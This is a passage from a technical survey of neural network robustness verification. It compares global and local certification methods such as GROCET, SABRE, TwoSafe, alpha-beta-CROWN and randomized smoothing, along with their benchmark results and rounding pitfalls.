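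The figure for Marabou is even harder to interpret. In every experiment, its average upper bound was at least 114% of the largest possible margin, and a bound above 100% covers no inputs. The size of the gap therefore depends largely on how high the binary search began. The comparison still shows that Marabou, used this way, rarely produced a useful guarantee within three hours.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also compared VHAGaR with a search for vulnerable images among 70,000 dataset samples. The search usually took a few minutes at most, but it can give only a lower bound, which was on average 9.2 times lower than VHAGaR's. For the 2,077-neuron network at ε = 0.05, the dataset search reached 12%, while the true value over all possible images is about 25%. The difference may come partly from a weaker search and partly from unrealistic images, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

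## Global proofs that bound the difference between two runs

A verifier can avoid most of the cases in an exhaustive search by tracking the difference between the two runs through the network, layer by layer. This gives an upper bound on how much the outputs can differ, which may be larger than the true worst case.

The small network shows why this works. Take inputs x and y within 0.1 of each other in the L-infinity norm, and write d1 = x1 − y1 and d2 = x2 − y2. The first neuron is active everywhere on the square, so it passes on its whole input difference, d1 + d2. The second neuron's inputs differ by d1 − d2. It passes on all of this difference if it is active in both runs, none if it is inactive in both, and part of it if it switches between the runs. Its outputs therefore differ by λ(d1 − d2) for some λ between 0 and 1, and

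f(x) − f(y) = (d1 + d2) + λ(d1 − d2) = (1 + λ)·d1 + (1 − λ)·d2.

Neither coefficient is negative, and they add up to 2. Since d1 and d2 are at most 0.1 in size, the outputs differ by at most 0.2, which is the true worst case. Bounding the two runs separately with zonotopes gave a bound of 3.

The size of the domain hardly matters here. Even on the whole plane, where the first neuron can switch too, the same reasoning gives 0.2. When a verifier relaxes the difference between the runs, the possible error at a neuron depends on how far apart its two inputs can be, which shrinks with ε. If the verifier relaxed each run separately, the error would depend on how widely the neuron's input varies over the domain.

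In a deep network, every neuron that can switch has its own λ, and these unknowns multiply from layer to layer. Practical methods therefore use linear bounds. If a neuron's input difference Δ lies between −u and u, its output difference lies between (Δ − u)/2 and (Δ + u)/2. For the second neuron u is 0.2, so

f(x) − f(y) ≤ (d1 + d2) + (d1 − d2 + 0.2)/2 = 1.5·d1 + 0.5·d2 + 0.1 ≤ 0.3.

The linear bound gives 0.3 instead of 0.2, but splitting on the sign of d1 − d2 recovers 0.2. If d1 − d2 is positive or zero, the second neuron's output difference lies between 0 and d1 − d2, so the total lies between d1 + d2 and 2·d1. If d1 − d2 is negative, the total lies between the same two values in the opposite order. Neither value exceeds 0.2 in absolute value.

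### Tracking the difference through every layer

Wang and colleagues use this idea in a method they call interleaving twin-network encoding. In the earlier encoding by Katz and colleagues, constraints connect the two copies of the network only at the inputs and outputs. The interleaving version adds a variable for the difference at every hidden neuron, and works through the network as follows:

1. Take one neuron and the two or three layers that lead up to it.
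2. Look up the ranges already found for the values and differences that enter those layers.
3. Find the range of the neuron's value and the range of its difference between the runs. Use linear bounds for most ReLUs, but treat a few exactly, choosing those where the linear bounds could be furthest off.
4. Repeat for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the output.

Each of these problems is small, and their number grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

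Wang and colleagues' worked example has three ReLUs and a true worst case of 0.2 for ε = 0.1. Without the difference variables, going through the network one layer at a time gives a bound of 1.5, because after the first layer the solver has no constraint that keeps the two runs close. With the difference variables, the same procedure gives 0.3.

The bounds were fairly tight for networks small enough to solve exactly. For four networks with 8 to 32 neurons that predict the fuel consumption of cars, the bounds were 13% to 40% above the true worst case at ε = 0.001. Reluplex took eight hours on the 16-neuron network and more than a day on the 32-neuron one. A mixed-integer solver took 74 seconds on the 32-neuron network but did not finish a 64-neuron network within a day. The interleaving method took 50 seconds on the 64-neuron network.

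*A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the optimisation solver with a faster calculation. Its tool, GROCET, works backwards from the output difference, substituting linear bounds for each layer until only the input difference remains. These bounds ignore whether a neuron is always active, so in the small network GROCET relaxes both neurons. The upper bound becomes d1 + 0.2, which is again at most 0.3. The calculation consists of matrix operations, which suit graphics processors. GROCET then tightens the bound by splitting on the sign of the difference at selected neurons, and a user can stop the splitting at any time and keep the best bound so far.

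The table compares the two methods over the whole input domain for the first of the two reported output scores. The attack column shows the largest change that projected gradient descent found starting from dataset images. The true worst case lies between this figure and the certified bounds.

| Network | ε | Attack | Interleaving method | GROCET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,416 neurons | 2/255 | 0.347 | 0.578 (4.8 hours) | 0.446 (0.3 hours) |
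| MNIST, 3,872 neurons | 2/255 | 0.453 | 0.874 (3.3 hours) | 0.718 (1.3 hours) |
| MNIST, 5,824 neurons | 2/255 | 0.519 | 1.521 (3.5 hours) | 1.412 (2.8 hours) |
| CIFAR-10, 6,352 neurons | 0.001 | 0.817 | 291 (5.7 hours) | 261 (1 hour) |
| CIFAR-10, 10,816 neurons | 0.001 | 1.136 | 1,287 (31 hours) | 848 (28 hours) |

In a 2023 summary, Wang and colleagues report that GROCET narrowed the gap between the certified bound and the attack by 9% to 60% on the MNIST networks. Its bounds are at most 2.7 times the difference the attack found on those networks, but about 750 times on the larger CIFAR-10 network. Part of that larger gap may exist because the attack searched only near dataset images and missed larger differences elsewhere. But errors in the bound also compound with depth. If each of the six hidden layers overestimated the difference by a factor of three, the final bound would be 729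 times too large. A bound of 848 on each score protects only predictions with margins above about 1,700, so we learn little about how robust that network is, even though GROCET can process 10,816 neurons.

Wang and colleagues applied their bound in the control loop of a simulated car that follows another car. A network estimates the distance between the cars from camera images of 24 × 48 pixels. The domain was a box with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. For ε = 2/255, they proved that a perturbation changes the estimate by at most 0.0568. The network's error on unperturbed images was at most 0.0730 over the dataset, so the two bounds add up to 0.1298. A separate analysis of the controller had shown that the car stays safe if the error is at most 0.14.

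The safety argument depends on the figure of 0.0730, which was measured on a dataset, not proven. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with adversarial perturbations, the error never exceeded 0.14 at ε = 2/255. At 5/255 it sometimes exceeded that, although the car stayed safe, and at 10/255 about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

### Splitting on differences

RaVeN, a verifier that Banerjee, Xu and Singh published in 2024, gets tighter bounds by combining the range of each difference with the state of the neuron in each run. For example, if a neuron is inactive in both runs, its output difference is exactly zero, however far apart its inputs are. According to Athavale and colleagues, RaVeN was developed for a different question, whether a single perturbation can make a network misclassify every input in a fixed set. Its bounds also apply to pairs of nearby inputs.

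RaVeN doesn't split, so it fails when its bounds are too loose. SABRE, by Fukuda and colleagues, first runs RaVeN and, if that fails, splits on the sign of a neuron's input difference. GROCET already split this way in 2022, and Fukuda and colleagues don't compare the two tools. SABRE's main addition is a way to choose which neuron to split on. It uses a second optimisation problem, the dual, whose value is a sum with a separate term for each neuron. SABRE can use these terms to estimate how much each split would tighten the final bound without trying the split.

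Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 queries, each a question of whether one score can change by more than a given amount between two inputs within ε of each other. The time limit was 7 minutes for ACAS Xu, 10 minutes for MNIST, and between 30 minutes and two hours for CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. The last column shows how many more queries they solved by splitting on the state of individual neurons instead, using the better of two methods for each dataset.

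| Dataset | Neurons | Queries | Solved by RaVeN | Further queries solved by SABRE | Further queries solved by splitting on individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

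Splitting on differences raised the number of solved queries from 115 to 319, or 39% of all queries. When Fukuda and colleagues chose the neurons at random, splitting solved 116 more queries instead of 204, so the gain depends partly on which neurons are split.

CIFAR-10 is the exception. At ε = 1/256, SABRE solved 5 further queries, while splitting on individual neurons solved 16. At ε = 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and splitting on individual neurons solved 4. When the two runs are very close, the range of each difference is already narrow, so splitting on its sign removes little error.

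SABRE is also incomplete, even with unlimited time. For example, a network with one input z between −1 and 1 that computes ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) simply outputs z, so a perturbation of 0.1 changes the output by 0.1. But SABRE's constraints allow both neurons to pass on the whole difference, which gives a bound of 0.2. Splitting on the sign of the difference doesn't tighten this bound. The verifier would have to split on the neurons' individual states to use the fact that they are never active together.

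The image results are global only within small boxes around seed images, with a radius of at most 12/256 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each box spans less than a tenth of each pixel's range, so covering all possible MNIST images would take more than 10⁸⁰⁰ boxes. The interleaving method and GROCET are not restricted to such boxes on MNIST.

### Differences and confidence

TwoSafe, the 2026 verifier by Athavale and colleagues, checks the one-sided and two-sided confidence conditions. It extends VeryDiff, a tool that compares two different networks on the same input. Like VeryDiff, it tracks three zonotopes through the layers, one for each run and one for the difference between them.

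The hard part is describing the inputs. VeryDiff can start with a difference of zero because both of its networks receive the same input. TwoSafe needs a description that includes every pair of inputs within ε of each other in the domain and, ideally, no other pairs. Researchers call a zonotope's unknowns, each between −1 and 1, its generators. Athavale and colleagues explain why the obvious choices of generators fail, using a single coordinate between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1:

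- With a shared generator, x and y are both 0.5 + 0.5a, and the difference is entered separately as 0.1b. This is unsound. The formulas force x and y to be equal, so the verifier never considers pairs such as (0, 0.1).
- With separate generators, x is 0.5 + 0.5a and y is 0.5 + 0.5b. This is sound, but the difference can be anything from −1 to 1, which is ten times too much. Entering the difference as an unrelated 0.1c keeps it small at first, but later steps combine the difference with x, and those bounds become loose.
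- With an added perturbation, x is 0.5 + 0.5a and y is 0.5 + 0.5a + 0.1b. This is sound too, but y now ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, so the verifier may report violations outside the domain. Reducing the shared part to 0.4a keeps y inside, but then x covers only 0.1 to 0.9, which is unsound.

TwoSafe gives x and y one shared generator and one separate generator each:

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b

y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c

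x − y = 0.05b − 0.05c.

The shared generator a sets a point between 0.05 and 0.95. The separate generators b and c then independently move x and y up to 0.05 away from that point. Both inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, but they are never more than 0.1 apart. For example, a = −1, b = −1 and c = 1 give the pair (0, 0.1). Athavale and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that this encoding contains every pair of values from 0 to 1 that are at most 0.1 apart, and no other pairs.

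The encoding also keeps the difference connected to the inputs. Suppose a later step needs the range of (x − y) − x/2. The true range is −0.55 to 0.05, and TwoSafe's generators reproduce it exactly. Using an unrelated generator for the difference gives a wider range, −0.6 to 0.1.

At the output, TwoSafe uses a linear solver to check every ordered pair of different labels (30 pairs for HAR's six labels). For each pair, the solver determines whether the first label can lead by ln(τ/(1 − τ)) in x's run while the second leads by the same margin in y's run, given the limits on the difference. For the one-sided condition, the second label only has to lead by any margin. If the solver rules out every pair, the property holds. If it finds a possible violation, TwoSafe runs the network on the corresponding inputs to check whether the violation is real, and splits if it is not.

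TwoSafe splits a generator rather than the input coordinate. Cutting the coordinate at 0.5 and checking each half separately would be unsound because it would miss the pair (0.48, 0.53), which has one input in each half. If TwoSafe splits the generator a at zero, x and y range from 0 to 0.55 in one part and from 0.45 to 1 in the other. The parts overlap by exactly ε, and each allowed pair falls inside at least one of them. TwoSafe can also split b or c, which narrows the perturbation rather than the region.

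The table shows TwoSafe's results with a time limit of two hours. An entry that gives a time means that TwoSafe proved the property. The CERN network classifies particles in a detector from 16 measurements.

| Network and ε | Condition | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, 80 neurons, 0.001 | One-sided | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout | 0.7 s | 2.4 s |
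| CERN, 80 neurons, 0.001 | Two-sided | Timeout | Timeout | 58 s | 38 s | 5.4 s |
| ACAS Xu, 300 neurons, 0.001 | One-sided | Timeout | 6,742 s | Not given | Not given | 182 s |
| ACAS Xu, 300 neurons, 0.001 | Two-sided | 6,914 s | 6,355 s | Not given | Not given | 146 s |
| HAR, 500 neurons, 0.001 | One-sided | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 2.4 s |
| HAR, 500 neurons, 0.001 | Two-sided | 11 s | 12 s | 10 s | 10 s | 6.3 s |
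| HAR, 500 neurons, 0.01 | One-sided | Out of memory | Out of memory | Timeout | Timeout | 2.5 s |
| HAR, 500 neurons, 0.01 | Two-sided | Counterexample | Timeout | Timeout | 11 s | 7.2 s |

Several of these runs were unnecessary, because the one-sided condition implies the two-sided one at the same or any higher threshold. The 1.4-second proof for HAR at τ = 0.6 therefore settles all ten cells for ε = 0.001. For the CERN network at τ = 0.9, proving the one-sided condition took 0.7 seconds and proving the weaker two-sided condition directly took 38 seconds, so it makes sense to try the one-sided condition first. The HAR proof also implies the two-sided condition at twice the perturbation size, ε = 0.002. The counterexample shows that both conditions fail at ε = 0.01 for τ = 0.6. Each sensor value ranges from −1 to 1, so 0.01 is 0.5% of the range.

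### Why the largest network was the easiest

At ε = 0.001, TwoSafe needed 1.4 seconds to prove the one-sided condition for 500 neurons at τ = 0.6. It needed almost two hours for 300 neurons at τ = 0.7, and two hours weren't enough for 80 neurons at τ = 0.8, so the number of neurons doesn't determine how hard the proof is.

One likely reason is that the HAR network, unlike the others, was trained with L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the first layer, a neuron's weighted input differs between the two runs by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, so smaller weights mean smaller differences from the start. TwoSafe needed no splits for any of the HAR proofs. But Athavale and colleagues didn't test a HAR network without the penalty, so they can't say how much of the advantage comes from it.

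Smaller weights may also make the property easier to satisfy. They tend to produce smaller scores and lower confidence, so fewer inputs exceed the confidence threshold above which the property applies. TwoSafe found confident inputs for HAR, so the proof isn't vacuous, but the share of realistic inputs above the threshold is unknown.

Depth is another likely reason, since the ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers and the error in the bounds can grow in each one. Its two-sided proofs took between 2,838 splits at τ = 0.99 and 168,798 at τ = 0.6. The domain was easier than the others because three of the five inputs could vary by only 0.08, 0.05 and 0.05. A proof for all inputs would presumably take much longer. TwoSafe found no ACAS Xu input that reached the confidence threshold, so even the restricted proof may apply to no inputs.

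TwoSafe may have timed out on the CERN network simply because the one-sided condition is false at τ = 0.8. Splitting cannot prove a false condition, and TwoSafe has no dedicated search for counterexamples. The two-sided condition does hold at that threshold, so any violation must involve a new label with a confidence of at most 0.8. An attack that searches for such pairs might settle the question quickly.

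### Tens of neurons or thousands

The table below shows one or two of the most demanding results for each verifier. All perturbation sizes are in the L-infinity norm.

| Verifier | Property | Domain | ε | Network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer solver | Largest change in the output | All inputs | 0.001 | Fuel consumption, 32 neurons | True worst case in 74 s |
| 2024 confidence-based verifier | One-sided, τ = 0.6 | All inputs | 0.1 | Bar exam, 7 neurons (at most 15 in other tests) | Proved in 2 s |
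| VHAGaR | Smallest sufficient margin | All images | 0.05 | MNIST, 2,077 neurons | 25% of the largest possible margin, almost exact |
| Interleaving method | Largest change in a score | All images | 2/255 | MNIST, 5,824 neurons | At most 1.52 (attack: 0.52) |
| GROCET | Largest change in a score | All images | 0.001 | CIFAR-10, 10,816 neurons | At most 848 (attack: 1.14) |
| TwoSafe | One-sided, τ = 0.6 | All inputs | 0.001 | HAR, 500 neurons | Proved in 1.4 s |
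| TwoSafe | One-sided, τ = 0.7 | A small box | 0.001 | ACAS Xu, 300 neurons | Proved in 6,742 s, possibly for no inputs |
| RaVeN and SABRE | One score changes by at most a given amount | Boxes of radius up to 12/256 around images | 1/256 to 3/256 | MNIST, 9,518 neurons | 50 of 156 queries solved |

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues gave a limit of tens of neurons for verifiers of confidence-based properties. These verifiers either prove the claim or fail. Wang and colleagues reported more than 5,000 neurons in 2022, but they counted differently. The interleaving method and GROCET always return some bound on the score changes, so every network these methods can process counts as certified, even when the bound is 848.

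A tight bound on score changes can also give a confidence guarantee. For the MNIST network with 3,872 neurons at ε = 2/255, GROCET bounds the changes in the two reported scores by 0.718 and 0.666, so the difference between those scores can change by at most 1.384. If the network turns its scores into confidences with softmax, a confidence above 0.8 requires the predicted label's score to exceed every other score by more than ln 4, or about 1.386. No allowed perturbation can therefore change a prediction with confidence above 0.8 from one of these two labels to the other.

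If the other eight scores have similar bounds, this network satisfies the one-sided condition at a threshold of roughly 0.8. It has almost eight times as many neurons as the HAR network. The same conversion is useless for the largest CIFAR-10 network, where the required margin is about 1,715.

SABRE's figure of 9,518 neurons isn't comparable with either claim, because its small domains leave far fewer neurons unstable.

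## Local certificates around individual inputs

A local certificate proves local robustness at one input. The verifier follows only one run of the network over a small box of inputs, so far fewer neurons are unstable than in a global proof. The best tools can therefore handle some networks with millions of parameters. Most of them compute linear bounds first and split on unstable neurons only if those bounds are too loose.

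### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line rises from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The lower line is αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier starts with the formula for the output and works backwards, replacing each unstable neuron by one of its lines, until only the network's inputs remain. The resulting linear function is lowest at a corner of the box, and the signs of its coefficients determine which corner.

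The choice of slope can decide a query. At the point (0.62, 0.56) in the small network, with ε = 0.1 in the L-infinity norm, the label is A and the second neuron is unstable. The lower line gives

f(x) ≥ (x1 + x2) + α(x1 − x2).

With α = 0, this shows only that f is at least 0.98, which is not enough to determine whether the label can change. With α = 1, the right-hand side becomes 2·x1, which is at least 1.04, so the verifier can prove that the label does not change.

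Each unstable neuron in a deep network needs its own slope. The original method, CROWN, sets these slopes by a simple rule, while its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time and the proof stays sound. The calculation runs well on graphics processors and, as Kaulen and colleagues report, also works for convolutional networks and transformers.

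### Splitting with alpha-beta-CROWN

Sometimes no slope gives a tight enough bound. At (0.38, 0.38), again with ε = 0.1, the label is B and f never exceeds 0.96 in the box. The upper line for the second neuron gives a bound of 1.06, which is above the threshold of 1. If the verifier splits on that neuron, f is 2·x1 in one case and x1 + x2 in the other. Both are easy to bound by 0.96, which completes the proof.

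The split also gives the verifier information about the inputs, because it fixes the sign of the neuron's input. α,β-CROWN uses this information by means of a multiplier, β. Take the box around (0.47, 0.62) and the case where the second neuron is active. There f = 2·x1, and the box alone guarantees only that this is at least 0.74. But x1 − x2 is not negative in this case, so for any β ≥ 0,

2·x1 ≥ 2·x1 − β(x1 − x2).

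With β = 2, the right-hand side is 2·x2, which is at least 1.04, so the active case is safe. The inactive case contains a counterexample at (0.37, 0.52), where f is 0.89.

α,β-CROWN optimises the slopes and multipliers together and computes bounds for many cases in parallel. It also adds cutting planes, extra linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron states. For smaller networks it can switch to mixed-integer programming. In 2025 its developers added a step that discards parts of a case already proved safe. On one family of control problems, this cut the total running time by more than half.

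### Exact upper bounds

A verifier can stop early if it finds a counterexample, but a gradient attack may miss one. In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) replace the attack with an optimisation problem that describes each ReLU exactly. They write the neuron's input as p − q, where p and q are non-negative and their product is zero, so the output is p. For example, an input of −1 gives p = 0 and q = 1.

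Any solution to this problem corresponds to an actual run of the network, so its margin is an upper bound on the lowest margin in the box. If the margin is negative, another label scores higher and the solution is a counterexample. β-CROWN supplies the lower bound. For the input (0.62, 0.56) in the small network, for example, the solver could return the corner (0.52, 0.46), where the margin is 0.04. The linear lower bound with α = 1 is also 0.04, so the lowest margin in the box is exactly 0.04.

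Each solution also includes a pattern of active and inactive neurons, which E-Globe uses to choose the next split. A split changes only a few constraints, so the solver can start from its previous solution. The solver allows the product of p and q to exceed zero by up to 10⁻⁵, so a user should rerun any counterexample on the original network.

The "ε-global" verification method of Li and colleagues considers a box around one input at a time, so it doesn't prove global robustness. "Global" refers to the lowest margin within that box, and ε is the gap at which the search stops. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method's upper bounds were much tighter than those from projected gradient descent.

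### Results from VNN-COMP

In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the regular track, or 95%. About 40% of these queries concern tiny networks that classify sentences, and it settled 92% of the rest. The table shows its results on some of the regular and extended benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Largest network (parameters) | Time limit per query | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
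|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 3.8 million | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10, ε = 1/255 | 76,000 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | At most 20 min on average | 17 | 1 | 0 |

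These shares depend heavily on which queries the organisers include. The designers of the transformer benchmark removed inputs that a simple bound calculation could certify or an attack could break, leaving only the difficult ones. Some of the VGG-16 queries allow only a single pixel to change, so the VGG-16 result doesn't show that verifiers can certify ImageNet classifiers of that size against perturbations of every pixel.

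Progress on small networks is easier to see. The ACAS Xu queries originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query.

The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 queries, and VGG-16 was again the largest network. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, came second. SuperSimple, which never splits, came ninth, partly because it entered every benchmark. The organisers also adopted a new query format that allows several runs of the same network in one property, so general-purpose verifiers can now receive two-run properties directly, without the larger network that Boetius and Leue had to build.

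### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and robustly, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for an MNIST network. The most effective attack showed that 52% of the inputs were vulnerable, so the upper limit was 48%. A verifier based on a demanding relaxation certified 22%. Running a less demanding verifier first, and the demanding one only on the remaining inputs, certified 36% and reduced the time from 156 to 72 minutes.

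The combination certified more inputs because the demanding verifier's solver failed on some that the less demanding verifier could certify. The true share was between 36% and 48%. Using only the demanding verifier would have underestimated the network's proven robustness by 14 percentage points.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) reported certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of about 64% for ε = 2/255 and 35% for ε = 8/255, both in the L-infinity norm. The training method combined a loss from attacks with a loss from proven bounds. Accuracy on unperturbed images was about 80% for the network trained for ε = 2/255 and 53% for the one trained for ε = 8/255.

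Networks trained only to resist attacks do much better under attack. At ε = 8/255, a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, 39 points above the certified figure, which comes from a different network. Part of the gap is robustness that nobody has proved, and part is accuracy that the certified network lost in training that made it easier to certify.

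Certifying a whole test set can take many hours. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, reduce this time by verifying several inputs together. Their tool, BaVerLy, works as follows:

1. Choose a few inputs that have the same label and activate similar sets of neurons.
2. Follow each input's box separately through the first layers.
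3. At an intermediate layer, combine the resulting regions and verify the rest of the network once for all of them.
4. If the proof fails, separate the input that may not be robust, verify it on its own and continue with the others.

Combining the boxes at the input would be much less effective, because even the two most similar MNIST test images differ by 0.33 in the L-infinity norm. A region containing both would include many irrelevant images and leave more neurons unstable. Later layers discard some of these differences. BaVerLy also adjusts how many inputs it combines based on earlier batches.

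BaVerLy, which verifies inputs in batches, was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying them one by one. It was up to 4.1 times as fast, which cut one analysis from 24 hours to 6. It remains sound and complete because it runs further checks whenever a batch fails. The speedup is useful for comparing networks, but it doesn't make larger perturbations or deeper networks easy to verify.

### Certificates from random noise

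Randomized smoothing can certify larger classifiers because it does not analyse their neurons. It uses an existing network, the base classifier, to build a smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, runs the base classifier on the noisy copies and returns the most common label.

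Suppose the base classifier gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. The smoothed classifier's label then cannot change within an L2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The formula is easiest to understand if the base classifier's border is a flat surface at distance R from the input. Noise then crosses the border only if its component toward the border exceeds R, so p = Φ(R/σ). The winning label loses its majority exactly when the input itself reaches the border. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that no other base classifier with the same p can make the smoothed label change at a shorter distance.

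Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples. With σ = 0.25, suppose that 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies receive the winning label. Then p is at least about 0.989 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a certified radius of 0.57. If 99 of only 100 copies received the label, the lower bound would be about 0.911 and the radius 0.34.

A certificate can therefore be wrong, but the user can limit the probability of error. At a limit of 0.1% per input, an evaluation that certifies 10,000 inputs should produce at most about 10 invalid certificates on average. Using more samples reduces the risk or increases the radius but takes longer. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius cannot exceed 0.95 at this noise level. More noise allows a larger radius, but the base classifier must then recognise noisier images.

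On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correct and robust for L2 perturbations of up to 0.5. They trained their base classifier, a standard 50-layer network called ResNet-50, on noisy images. Each certificate took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. The smoothed classifier also needs many runs of the base classifier to make an ordinary prediction, although fewer than for a certificate.

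An L2 radius of 0.5 is small if an attacker can change every pixel. ImageNet inputs have 150,528 coordinates, so an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by at most 0.5/√150,528, or about 0.0013, which is a third of one brightness level. The guarantee is more useful against changes to a small part of the image. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may still be easy to attack.

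### Inputs that arrive after testing

A certificate for a test image proves nothing about images outside its box. Since the closest pair of MNIST test images is 0.33 apart, a certificate with ε = 0.3 for one test image doesn't cover any of the others. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that designers often use local results on a test set to estimate global robustness, but that this gives no guarantee for other inputs. If future inputs resemble the test set, certified accuracy is a reasonable estimate of how often the network will classify them correctly and robustly, but it doesn't show whether the network will do so for any particular new input.

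A system can instead run the verifier on each input when it arrives and reject the input if the proof fails. Suppose an attacker has perturbed an image by at most ε before the system receives it. If the system certifies the perturbed image at ε, the network must give the original image the same label, because the original lies inside the certified box. The attack has therefore not changed the network's answer, though the network may misclassify both images.

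With a sound verifier, this arrangement satisfies a global condition without a global proof:

for every x and y with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, if the system accepts x, then class(x) = class(y).

This resembles the one-sided confidence condition, with a certificate in place of the confidence threshold. It doesn't guarantee that the system will accept any particular input, so an attacker can make the system reject an image by moving it close to the border. The attacker can't do this if the original image is locally robust at 2ε and the verifier can always find a proof when one exists, because any perturbed copy within ε is then robust at ε.

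Frequent rejections make such a system less useful. De Palma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 classified about 80% of the test images correctly, but only about 64% were also certified. A system using it would therefore reject about 16% of the test images even though the network classified them correctly.

Certifying each input as it arrives can also take too long. A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame, whereas a VNN-COMP verifier may use 100 seconds. One pass of linear bound propagation is much faster than a search with splits but certifies fewer inputs. Networks with a known Lipschitz bound can provide certificates with hardly any extra computation. In analysing a medical scan, which is less urgent, a delay of a few minutes may be acceptable if a doctor can examine the rejected cases.

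### Proofs over regions

A designer can also certify regions before deployment, so that the guarantee covers any future input inside them. DeepSafe, a method from Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), looks for such regions in labelled data. It groups nearby inputs into clusters and splits them until each cluster contains only one label. It then defines a region around the centre of each cluster and uses Reluplex to check whether the network ever gives an input there a particular wrong label. If the check finds a counterexample, DeepSafe can try a smaller region.

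The regions depend on the data rather than on one chosen input, and their size can vary, but they still leave gaps between clusters. The method assumes that all inputs in a region should have the same label, which labelled examples cannot prove. If this assumption is false, a successful check may certify a wrong label.

When the network has few inputs, the designer can divide the whole operating domain into boxes. The verifier checks each box and splits any that it cannot settle. For robustness at ε, it has to prove that the label is constant in the box and everywhere within ε of it.

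In the small network with ε = 0.05, this works for 16 of the 25 equal boxes that cover the square. Every input in those boxes is therefore locally robust, including inputs that nobody has tested. These boxes cover 64% of the square. Splitting the other nine can raise the share to about 85%, but not to 100%, because inputs too close to the border are not robust. When an input arrives, the system only has to look up its box. If the box has no proof, the system can use a conventional backup controller.

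The same approach is plausible for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. At the 2025 competition's limit of 116 seconds per query, one machine could check the 3,125 boxes from the earlier calculation in about four days. The proofs may take longer near borders, where the verifier has to split the boxes. For images, as shown earlier, there are too many boxes to check.

VNN-COMP includes proofs over complete low-dimensional domains. One benchmark has networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, many of which are zero. In 2025, five tools settled all 32 queries over the square where both inputs lie between −2 and 2. Another benchmark checks safety conditions over the entire state space of control systems with two to six dimensions. α,β-CROWN proved six of the benchmark's 12 claims and refuted the other six. These queries concern single runs rather than global robustness, but the results show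 that a network with many parameters can be feasible to verify if it has few inputs.

### When the deployed network rounds differently

All these proofs may fail to cover the deployed network if they don't account for its rounding. Szász and colleagues showed in 2025 that safe bounds on the output of the ideal network, which computes with exact real numbers, do not solve this problem. For example, interval arithmetic can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the exact result always lies between them, but the deployed network's result can still lie outside these bounds.

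For example, in the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from the first section, a verifier that adds 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ first gets exactly 1 and has no rounding error to allow for. But a deployed network that adds from left to right in single precision gets 0.

Rounding also affected the results of VNN-COMP 2025, although nobody had set out to exploit it. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, once with exact checks of the counterexamples and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. On SoundnessBench, where every query has a planted counterexample, the tools CORA and NeuralSAT together reported 30 proofs. All 30 earned points under the exact checks but penalties when the tolerance was applied.

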